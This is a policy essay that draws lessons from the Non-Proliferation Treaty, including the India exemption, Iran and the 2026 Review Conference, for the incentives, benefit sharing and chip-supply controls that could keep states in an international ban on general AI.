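Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argues that a power programme adds technical capacity but also attracts scrutiny and makes sanctions more damaging, since the country could lose some of its electricity supply. In the terms used earlier, it raises both the temptation $T$ and the loss $L$.

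Miller's result doesn't necessarily contradict Fuhrmann's, because they measured different things. A cooperation agreement may bring little more than training and a research reactor, which give a country lasting skills. A power station needs fuel and parts for decades, often from abroad. Help is therefore safer when it makes a country dependent on suppliers than when it builds the country's own skills, though most projects do some of each.

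### Weighing membership against assistance

Treaty membership and civil nuclear assistance often came together, but Fuhrmann's work suggests that membership reduces the risk that a state will pursue weapons, while assistance raises it. In 2016 Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members were less likely to pursue weapons, even after correcting for the fact that states with little interest in weapons were the most willing to join.

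Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state outside the treaty has a 1% chance each year of starting a weapons programme. Membership lowers this to 0.4%, and civil nuclear help doubles it to 0.8%. The offer of help then lowers the state's risk from 1% to 0.8% if it persuades the state to join, but raises it from 0.4% to 0.8% if the state would have joined anyway.

Whether the offer reduces the total risk depends on $f$, the share of recipients that joined because of it. If membership multiplies the risk by $m$ and assistance multiplies it by $a$, the offer helps when

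$$f > \frac{m(a-1)}{1-m}.$$

Here $m$ is 0.4 and $a$ is 2, so the offer lowers the overall risk only if more than two thirds of recipients joined because of it. If suppliers gave only help that raised the risk by a quarter, one sixth would be enough. Gibbons and Fuhrmann could both be right, and the net effect would depend on a share that neither has estimated. The formula also assumes that outsiders get no help. Before 1974 outsiders often got help, so assistance probably raised the risk while bringing in few members.

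### The exemption for India

In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that recipients must open all their nuclear material to inspection. India agreed to separate its civil and military plants, put the civil ones under IAEA inspection and continue its moratorium on testing. It kept its weapons and could now import reactors and uranium without joining the NPT. Critics objected that importing fuel for its power stations would let India use more of its own scarce uranium for bombs.

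India's exemption weakened the participation condition for everyone else by showing that a country could stay outside the treaty, build weapons and still get the benefit. But it came 34 years after India's first test, and India had struggled to get foreign fuel and reactors for most of that time. For a government with an annual discount factor of 0.9, a benefit that starts 34 years late is worth about 3% of the same benefit starting now, or about 17% with a factor of 0.95. A smaller state also couldn't count on similar treatment, since Washington wanted India as a partner against China. Pakistan asked for an exemption and did not get one, though China has built reactors there.

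No member left the treaty because of the exemption. Its more lasting effect was probably on what members believe about suppliers. Cleary, in *Persuading countries to forgo nuclear fuel making*, finds something similar in American efforts to stop countries from building enrichment and reprocessing plants. Policymakers often failed to put non-proliferation above Washington's other goals when success required it.

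### Complaints about access and the extension of 1995

Treaty members have also complained that they get less than Article IV promised. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides outside the treaty what its members will export, and has been especially reluctant to share enrichment and reprocessing technology. Many developing countries see this as a few exporters rewriting a right that all the parties agreed on. An American statement in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* dismisses as "spurious" some states' claims that others are wrongfully blocking their nuclear programmes or access to technology.

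The text allows both readings. Paragraph 1 ties the right to compliance with the ban on weapons, and "fullest possible" doesn't specify an amount. This vagueness let suppliers withhold the most dangerous technology without formally breaking the treaty, but left recipients feeling cheated.

The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which a conference had to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 members made it permanent, alongside commitments on disarmament and a stronger review process. With a fixed term, non-nuclear states could have pressed the nuclear powers by making each renewal depend on progress in disarmament. They gave up that leverage, but the decision also removed the danger that the treaty would lapse during a dispute.

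The nuclear powers have not disarmed since. Nine states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and Russia and the United States had 90% of them, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Members review the treaty every five years, and an early draft of the 2026 conference document included the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty doesn't imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Later drafts omitted it, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

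### Iran after the strikes

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970 and says its programme is peaceful, but it has enriched uranium to near weapons grade. In June 2025, shortly after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Inspectors have had no access to the key sites since, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and in September the board reported Iran's non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

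Iran was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in early December 2026. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire en Iran*, 2026). Lawmakers had introduced a withdrawal bill in March, and the head of parliament's national security committee says parliament could pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave (Kommersant, *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*). The treaty requires only three months' notice to withdraw.

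"The NPT has brought us no benefit," said Ebrahim Rezaei, the committee's spokesman, in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. He complained that it had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers. The treaty contains no promise of such protection, but his complaint suggests that access to reactors means little to a government that fears bombing.

The bill's supporters also hope to keep the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology after Iran leaves the treaty. They propose developing it with friendly countries, including BRICS members such as Russia and China. This would work only if those countries agreed. Russia built Iran's one nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and supplies its fuel, but Kommersant reports that the Kremlin doesn't want Iran to leave. If Russia would stop supplying Iran after it left, these benefits are still a reason for Iran to stay.

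Since February 2026 Bushehr has also been the only place in Iran that the IAEA has inspected on site, according to a Western statement quoted in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Perhaps Iran allows these inspections because Bushehr depends on foreign fuel. But Iran also has less to hide at a power station than at an enrichment plant, so the inspections don't prove that the fuel supply is working as an inducement.

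The strikes have given Iran a new argument against inspection. Its ambassador to the IAEA asked whether attackers could use what inspectors learn to plan further strikes, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, replies that transparency is the best protection against attack. That is a fair point if a state's enemies would believe the inspectors. A state that doubts its enemies would believe them could reasonably fear showing inspectors where its plants are, but Iran would also have a reason to claim this fear if it were hiding a weapons programme.

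Iran may be staying in the treaty mainly because leaving would look like a rush to build a bomb and invite another attack. If so, the threat of attack stops Iran from leaving but also gives it a reason to keep inspectors out.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The latest review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president decided not to put the document forward.

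Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the conference's outcome on a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and argues that these conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious disarmament talks. Flatoff and Kimball support this second account, noting that the five accuse one another of building up or testing weapons, yet worked together to remove specific commitments that would have bound them all.

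The conference's failure changed no state's legal obligations or access to technology. Inspections and export rules continue between conferences, so a failed conference is weak evidence that members are about to leave. It is better evidence that non-nuclear states can't get the disarmament they thought they were owed. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes divisions that remained six months after the conference, over civil nuclear technology as well as weapons.

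### What carries over to AI

Before 1974, nuclear suppliers gave outsiders much of what they gave members. Suppliers of AI chips or tool AI could avoid this mistake. A coalition that sold freely and imposed conditions only after the first breach would already have trained and equipped some of the states it most needed to restrain. Nuclear suppliers had time to correct this, since India's first nuclear test came 14 years after its Canadian reactor started up. A state might need far less time to misuse a large data centre.

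Miller's finding also seems likely to apply to a ban on general AI, and that is a reason to prefer benefits that a state has to keep getting from abroad. A coalition that wanted a large outsider as an ally would probably be tempted to exempt it from the rules, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India.

The NPT let the leading powers keep their nuclear weapons, whereas a general AI ban would apply to the United States and China too. This would avoid the kind of grievance that has built up over Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause. It would also make the ban harder to start, since the countries most likely to supply its incentives would be giving up the most.

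Inspection would also be harder. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons generally need about 90%, so inspectors can weigh and sample the material to see what a plant has been making. An AI chip is physically the same whether it is training a permitted model or a forbidden one. The amount of computation is a rough substitute for enrichment, but the capability that a given amount can produce changes quickly. The IAEA uses a threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a state might need for a first bomb, and the physics behind that number doesn't change. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds every year, as Scher and colleagues assume for the computation behind a given AI capability, 25 kilograms would become about 300 grams in four years.

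The NPT has also survived failures that an AI ban might not. Four more states have nuclear weapons today than in 1968, though most others have chosen to do without them. Each new arsenal increased the danger, but the existing nuclear powers could deter its owner, and its neighbours could look to allies for protection. If the MIRI Technical Governance Team is right that a single reckless project could nullify everyone's restraint, a ban on general AI with the NPT's record would have failed the first time a state outside it built such a system. But a treaty with a few holdouts could still be worth keeping if general AI proved powerful but containable, as nuclear weapons have been so far.

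## Sharing the benefits of permitted tool AI

Under a ban on general AI, tool AI could play the role that reactors play in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Helping members with it would be a form of benefit sharing, which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines broadly as efforts to widen and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and other benefits.

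People want benefit sharing for different reasons. Dennis and colleagues list economic growth in poorer countries, those countries' ability to shape technology for themselves, and the strategic interests of the leading AI states. These aims can conflict: a donor who wanted to reduce poverty would offer medical AI to every poor country, but a coalition that used it as an inducement would have to deny it to patients in countries that stayed out.

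Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things suppliers could share: the resources for developing AI (computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and the money made from AI.

### Comparing the options

The table rates five benefits on four of the qualities an inducement needs. Sharing model weights means giving the recipient its own copy of a model. With hosted access, the supplier runs the model in its own data centres and people use it over the internet, as they do with ChatGPT. A supervised computing cluster is a group of AI chips that inspectors monitor. The ratings are rough judgements for a world where the ban is in force and the shared models are tool AI.

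| Benefit | Gain to the recipient | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Does it help breakout? | Can non-members get it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Large if it has chips and engineers | No, only future updates | Somewhat, as a base for further training | Usually, once copies spread |
| Hosted access | Large if it has good internet | Yes, almost at once | A little | In part, through resale or disguised connections |
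| Supervised computing cluster | Large, with many uses | Easily if the cluster is abroad, hardly if it is on the recipient's soil | Yes, if inspectors lose control of it | Not easily, while members control chip supply |
| Technical training | Slow to arrive but lasting | No | Yes, if it covers how to build general models | Often, through universities and migration |
| Cash | Depends on what it buys | Future payments only | Indirectly | Only if someone else pays |

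Hosted access can be worth a lot relative to local incomes, but many people lack the internet connection to use it. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, and a year of it came to at least 20% of average annual income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues also report that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. A government there might prefer cables and electricity. The value of one resource often depends on having others, so a computing cluster does little for a country without engineers. Cash avoids this problem because the recipient can buy whatever it lacks.

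The countries that would gain most from cheap access to permitted tool AI are mostly the ones least able to build general AI. A government whose own companies make leading models would gain little from access to foreign ones. Benefit sharing therefore seems better at attracting many members than at keeping the few whose exit would wreck the ban.

A supplier can reduce the breakout risk by choosing what kind of computing it shares. Dennis and colleagues distinguish cloud services that give users direct control of the hardware from services that come with ready-made tools. The ready-made kind is less flexible but probably leaves less room for a banned project. Dennis and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies could classify what customers are running, to check that nobody is using shared computing to train a dangerous model.

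Technical training is harder to control. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their draft would restrict, and verification would rely partly on interviewing them. A programme that taught people to build large models would add to that number, while one that taught doctors to use a diagnostic tool would not. Trained people may also leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there, so some of the benefit of a training programme could go to the supplier.

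Some benefits make poor inducements because withdrawing them would hurt the supplier. The United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, because a satellite collision would harm everyone. Similarly, if a coalition punished a country by cutting off its access to AI that detects disease outbreaks, the next epidemic might reach the coalition's members sooner. The coalition would do better to share such tools with everyone and rely on something else to keep states in the ban.

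### What the supplier can take back

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) warns that a recipient might leave an agreement and keep the computing power and model weights it had received. He wants benefits that strengthen the recipient without making the agreement vulnerable if the recipient defects. These aims are in tension, because the recipient remains dependent if the supplier can easily withdraw a benefit, but has no further reason to stay for a benefit that can't be withdrawn once delivered.

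Suppose hosted access is worth $5 billion a year to a member with a discount factor of 0.9. If a breach would end the service, the member has $45 billion more to lose by cheating. Giving the member equally useful model weights instead would add nothing to what it stands to lose, because it could keep running its copy after it left.

The supplier could still withhold updates. If the old copy lost 25% of its remaining value each year compared with the updated version, missing the updates would cost the member about $35 billion in present value. If it lost only 5% a year, the cost would be about $16 billion. Under a ban, the cost would probably be closer to the lower figure, because general models would stop improving and only narrow tools would get better. Weights are therefore an even weaker incentive to stay in a ban than they would be if AI were still advancing quickly.

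Hosted access creates dependence. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that had planned around a benefit could be more vulnerable after losing it than it was before receiving it. Suppose hospitals and ministries have reorganised their work around the service, so that losing it suddenly would also cost $20 billion once. The figures then depend on how likely the member thinks it is, each year, that the supplier will cut it off even though it has complied:

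| Yearly chance of an unfair cut-off | Value of accepting the service | Loss from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 billion | $63 billion |
| 10% | $17 billion | $30 billion |
| 30% | less than nothing | $12 billion |

Dependence gives a member more to lose by cheating if it trusts its supplier, but makes the offer less attractive if it doesn't. At a 30% chance of an unfair cut-off, the country does better to turn the offer down. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary of the same study, note that leading AI states may welcome dependence as a source of influence. But if a supplier used this influence in, for example, a dispute over fishing rights, every member would raise its estimate of the chance of an unfair cut-off. The harm to the ban could outweigh what the supplier gained in the dispute.

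A coalition could offer weights or training to help persuade a country to join, since the country would know that nobody could take them back. Hosted services could then give it something to lose by cheating. Some countries would probably take the weights or training and leave, so the coalition should share only those it wouldn't mind a non-member having.

### Who proposes what

Most proposals for benefit sharing assume that a few countries will keep developing the most advanced AI. In O'Keefe's proposal, the United States and its democratic allies would lead a group whose members would regulate the most advanced AI in their own countries, share its benefits, and use measures such as export controls on chips to stop non-members from undercutting these efforts. The countries that gained most from AI would have to contribute, and the sharing would compensate others for the burden of regulation.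 Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, training and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and software.

O'Keefe says his plan works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. It therefore offers recipients a share in frontier AI that keeps improving. Under a ban, the leading countries would have less to offer each year than he assumes, but they would also accept the main restriction themselves.

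*Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that it is in America's interest for the US government to offer other states money or monitored access to private models. One purpose is to bring states into a coalition on safe AI development, and that purpose would carry over to a ban. The other is to secure the American lead in advanced AI so that developers have more time for safety work. This would not carry over, because a ban would end the race. The essay separates benefit sharing from power sharing, which changes the balance of power between supplier and recipient, though the line between the two is fuzzy, as the essay notes. A rival asked to give up general AI might accept nothing less than power sharing, because cheap access to medical software would do little to make it feel safe.

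The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends helping other countries get useful AI applications to reduce their demand for their own advanced computing power. CNAS also wants to protect the American lead in computing, but the same approach would suit a ban. A country that could rent good tools would have less reason to build large data centres, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more about fairness to countries that might otherwise miss out. It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Non-proliferation is a looser requirement than a ban, since it can leave those capabilities with the countries that already have them.

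Of these proposals, only the draft by Scher and colleagues assumes a ban. Much of what it offers members is permission to run existing AI and to train narrow systems under supervision. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips so that members could use the chips more freely and with fewer inspections. Granting permission requires little from the coalition beyond the inspections, and the permission could become more valuable as the devices improved, though it would not help a country that has no chips.

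Recipients have reasons to doubt that promised transfers will be made. Rich countries have long had a target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. Existing AI programmes are small. An American partnership to widen access to AI in developing countries pledged $100 million, a fiftieth of the yearly benefit in the example above. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, add that developing countries have provided genetic resources for research in richer ones but have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products.

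Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that a country with a large market, such as India, could bargain for better terms. It might demand advanced AI and the means to develop it at home. The ban's members would have to refuse part of that demand. They could offer India help building its own tool AI, but a government that wanted full technological independence would see the limit as another form of dependence, even if the United States and China accepted the same limit.

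### Do very large gains make sharing easy?

A more hopeful argument is that AI could create so much wealth that states would willingly share it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. It argues that each should agree because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of controlling everything. It adds that the country in the lead should likewise prefer 80% of a very large total to an 80% chance of all of it. Cooperation might also make the total larger.

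The gamble and the guarantee both give a state 20% on average, so the argument for preferring the guarantee depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a state values wealth by its square root, meaning each extra unit matters less than the one before. It values the sure 20% at 0.45 and the gamble at 0.2, and would accept a sure 4% in place of the gamble. Diminishing returns are plausible for food, housing and medicine, but less so for military power, where a small advantage over a rival can decide a war.

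Rivalry can make a larger total a reason to reject cooperation. Suppose that a race would produce gains of 100 for the winner, and that cooperation would produce 1,000, with 80% going to the stronger state and 20% to the weaker. The weaker state would get 200 by cooperating, ten times its average gain from a race that it has a 20% chance of winning. But if it counts half of its rival's gain as a loss to itself, cooperation is worth 200 minus 400, or −200, while the race is worth −20 on average, so it would rather race. It would need more than a third of the gains from cooperation to benefit from a larger total.

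A ban weakens the argument further because it rules out superintelligence, the source of most of this wealth. Members could share only the smaller gain from tool AI. Suppose each state's share of that gain equals its chance of winning a race, and both states value wealth by its square root. Ignoring the risk of catastrophe, a state with a 20% chance of winning would prefer the ban if tool AI were worth at least a fifth as much as general AI. A leader with an 80% chance would need tool AI to be worth at least four fifths as much. If the race carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the leader would need tool AI to be worth about 65% as much, which is still a lot to expect from tools that can't do most intellectual work. Shared abundance is therefore a fairly good reason for a laggard to accept a ban, but a poor one for a leader unless it thinks general AI is very dangerous.

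The ban makes the promise to share benefits easier to believe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that the winner of a race would no longer have a reason to share, and that it is very hard to make a promise to share credible. If nobody builds general AI, the suppliers still need other states to refrain from building it, so they have a reason to keep sharing.

Private pledges depend on large gains too. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, AI companies would commit to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Companies that sold only tool AI would probably never reach it. Even if profits grow, a pledge may not last. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, with the excess going to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the cap to attract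 investment. A coalition that wanted steady money for its members would do better to tax tool AI from the start, though the payments would be smaller.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

A coalition can't use access to AI as an incentive if non-members can download something almost as good. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable chips can run the models. Dennis and colleagues judged in January 2025 that the best open-weight models were relatively close to the best closed ones. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded publicly available models such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times in all.

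Open-weight models may not stay that close. Dennis and colleagues think the future of these models could depend on competition among AI companies, which economies of scale in training and some proposed regulations might weaken. How much a country would lose by using a weaker model depends on the task. It might lose a great deal when writing difficult software but hardly anything when translating official forms.

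Even an imperfect substitute can remove most of the incentive to stay in the ban. If hosted access to the best model is worth $5 billion a year and a free model would provide $4 billion of that, a country that leaves loses only $1 billion a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threat of a cut-off is then worth $9 billion instead of $45 billion.

A ban would not recall models that people have already downloaded, so non-members could keep using them indefinitely. These models include DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which took more computation to train than the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow. Because the ban would also stop members from training much better general models, these free models would not fall far behind. Exclusive access to a general chatbot is therefore unlikely to keep members in a ban.

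New narrow tools are more promising. After the ban began, members could develop a system for designing drugs or running a power grid and offer it only as a hosted service, without publishing its weights. Companies already exclude whole countries from hosted services. In January 2025, for example, ChatGPT was unavailable in China, Russia, Iran and several other states. Individuals can get around such limits with software that hides their location, but a health ministry would find it hard to run a national service that way. The coalition would have to protect the weights from theft for as long as it wanted to use the tool as an inducement, since one stolen copy could supply every non-member. Keeping the weights secret would also stop outside researchers from improving the tools and make members as dependent on the supplier as in the earlier example.

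Non-members would also need computing power to run whatever they downloaded. Dennis and colleagues note that this can be expensive even when the model is free. A country that couldn't buy enough chips might be unable to offer even a good free model to all its hospitals. A coalition can therefore keep computing power exclusive more easily than most of the software that runs on it.

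## Chip supply as a benefit that must be renewed

A country can keep a copy of a model forever, but the chips that run it break down with use and fall behind newer ones. The MIRI Technical Governance Team therefore expects countries outside its proposed agreement to have less and less useful AI hardware over time. A recipient that wants to keep its computing power has to buy new chips every few years, which gives it a recurring reason to stay in a ban.

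### Who controls the supply

A few companies dominate each step in making an advanced AI chip. The table combines the MIRI team's account of the supply chain with statements about China from *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Lithography is the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light.

| Step | Who leads | China's position |
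|---|---|---|
| Design | American companies, mostly Nvidia | Huawei and Cambricon make chips that are well behind Nvidia's best |
| Fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan, in only a couple of plants | SMIC and Hua Hong struggle to make advanced chips in large volumes |
| Lithography | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines | A Shenzhen laboratory has a prototype EUV machine, probably years from commercial use |
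| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States | Trying to build its own industry, with slow progress |

The MIRI team thinks that if the United States, China and close American allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

Because a few countries dominate the chip supply chain, they can easily deny chips to others, but it is also harder to promise a member that its supply will continue. The member relies on several governments, any of which might stop exports for its own reasons. If the United States, Taiwan and South Korea each had an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year, there would be a 14% chance that at least one did. As with hosted access to AI, a risk of that size could make the offer much less valuable to a member.

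### What a cut-off leaves behind

Suppose a state has 100,000 chips that each last five years, and buys 20,000 a year to replace the ones that wear out. (Five years is an assumption, though large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six.) If its supplier stops selling just after a delivery, the state has 100,000 chips in the first year, 80,000 in the second, then 60,000, 40,000 and 20,000. That adds up to 300,000 chip-years, each being one chip working for one year. If the supplier stopped just before a delivery, the state would have 200,000 chip-years.

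If each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, the whole stock would pass the draft agreement's training limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in seven hours. The draft allows inspections at 24 hours' notice when members have credible concerns, which would be too late to stop such a run. Nobody knows how much computation general AI would need, but even a run a thousand times larger than the limit would take about 290 days, so the state could finish it before the first 20,000 chips wore out.

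The penalty, meanwhile, grows slowly. Suppose the full stock of chips is worth $5 billion a year to the state after costs, and a cut-off reduces that benefit by $1 billion in the second year, $2 billion in the third, and so on up to the full $5 billion a year from the sixth. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is worth about $37 billion today, compared with $45 billion if the state lost the whole benefit from the second year. For a less patient government with a discount factor of 0.7, the figures are about $6 billion and $12 billion. The delay therefore removes a larger share of the penalty for less patient governments, which are already the hardest to deter.

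It matters even more for a government that expects its breakout to succeed, since that government counts only its losses before then. If success took three years, the government would lose $3 billion of computing in that time and still have 80% of the computing power it would have had as a member in good standing. It would lose $10 billion if the supplier could withdraw everything after the first year.

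Obsolescence constrains breakout less than it appears to, because a government that wants general AI for its own security can run chips that are too slow or expensive to compete in a market. Better algorithms would also let the remaining chips do more. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the 80,000 chips left in the second year could do as much as 240,000 could have done in the first. The ban also limits research, but a state openly breaking out would presumably ignore those limits too.

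Shorter chip lives would help somewhat. If chips lasted three years, the state would need 33,000 new ones a year, and a cut-off would leave it with 200,000 chip-years. But it would still have all its chips in the first year and could do the 290-day run then.

Keeping chips at monitored sites lets the coalition know where they are and makes it much harder to start a banned run in secret, but it doesn't reduce the number left after a cut-off. The MIRI team would also require a state that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, so the coalition wouldn't have to wait for the chips to wear out. A state leaving to build general AI probably wouldn't cooperate, so this rule works best for states that leave for other reasons.

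### Chips that need permission to run

A supplier could make the penalty take effect much faster by selling chips that work only while they have a valid licence. This is one use of the hardware guarantees that Aarne and Petrie propose. A separate security processor would control the AI chip, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. If the owner broke the ban, the coalition would stop renewing the licence, and the chip would shut down when the licence expired.

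The table shows how much computing power the state in the example would have left, assuming the licence can't be bypassed.

| Arrangement | Chip-years left after a cut-off | Multiple of the draft's training limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips last five years, no licence | 300,000 | 3,800 |
| Chips last three years, no licence | 200,000 | 2,500 |
| Licence renewed every three months | up to 25,000 | 320 |
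| Licence renewed every month | up to 8,300 | 100 |
| Chips in the supplier's own country | none | none |

A three-month licence would stop the 290-day run less than a third of the way through. But even a one-month licence would leave enough computation for 100 runs at the limit. If a much smaller run could produce something dangerous, the chips would also have to check what they were computing and block forbidden runs from starting.

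Existing chips have no such device. Aarne and Petrie want owners to register them, since a government could otherwise stockpile them and train banned models on them. Wear helps the coalition here, because if every new chip needed a licence, the state in the example would have 20,000 fewer unlicensed chips each year and none after five years. The transition would take longer if the state had stored some chips, because a chip that isn't running hardly wears out.

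It would also be hard to get a rival to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. They propose designing the device jointly, with each side justifying every choice, or putting two security processors in each chip, one from each bloc, so that the chip locks if their outputs differ. Two processors would cost more, but they suggest that raising the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost would be tolerable.

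Inspectors would then have to check that factories followed the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose closely examining a random one in every thousand finished devices. If a government had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would catch at least one 63% of the time. With 10,000 compromised devices, detection would be almost certain. A small number could easily get through, but they would be less useful for training a large model than for smuggling one out of the system.

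Companies are already using simpler tools. According to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026), Nvidia will require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use software that verifies the identity and location of their chips. The software already monitors more than 100,000 processors. It could help a coalition find chips that a member had moved, but finding chips falls far short of being able to switch them off.

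With licensed chips, as with hosted access, a compliant member has to fear being cut off unfairly. Recent American policy gives it plenty of reason to worry.

### American chip exports since 2025

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which extended controls to most of the world and put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them. Most countries were in the middle tier, and each could buy the equivalent of roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027. A government could double this cap by reaching an agreement with Washington on export controls and security.

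This was close to the kind of inducement a ban might use, although it rewarded alignment with American security policy. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before countries and companies had to start complying. A government that had made concessions to get a higher cap would have got nothing for them.

Trump then used chips in his dealings with China. After a summit with Xi Jinping, he said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 processors to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Officials would review each application, and sales to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers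 for domestic use. The chips also had to pass through the United States for testing and were subject to a 25% tariff on entry. None of these conditions required China to limit its own AI research.

China took few of the chips. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers and Nvidia had delivered nothing, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). It isn't clear how much the leaders discussed the matter. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not a major topic, while Trump said first that the issue hadn't come up and then that it had. In July more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible, as Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported. The first chips arrived by August, with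 Beijing licensing imports case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company could buy up to 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. (Fudan University gives a limit of 75,000.)

In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not say why. It had sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Even if all ten approved buyers had received 10,000, there would have been six times as many chips waiting in Hong Kong as delivered.

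China turned down most of the benefit. AsiaOne attributes this to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. Fudan University adds that routing the chips through the United States raised fears of tampering and back doors, and that China is unlikely to build critical infrastructure on a foreign supply it considers unstable. As a Chinese university, Fudan has reasons to present Beijing's choice as a response to American behaviour, but the worry about stability turned out to be reasonable.

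On 16 November, days before another summit, the US Commerce Department restricted a second source of computing power, the American chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that these rentals became possible after Trump withdrew the diffusion rule. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that they supplied 24% of China's AI computing. Overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with a lot of computing power now need an American licence, and existing providers have 90 days to get one. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that the rule also tightens exports to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk that chips will end up elsewhere.

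The historian Miller recalls in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that some analysts had argued for letting China rent chips because this would give the United States leverage if China became dependent on them. Washington has now given up much of that leverage without asking for restraint in return. China had made no promise about general AI, so it learned from the new rule only that access can end.

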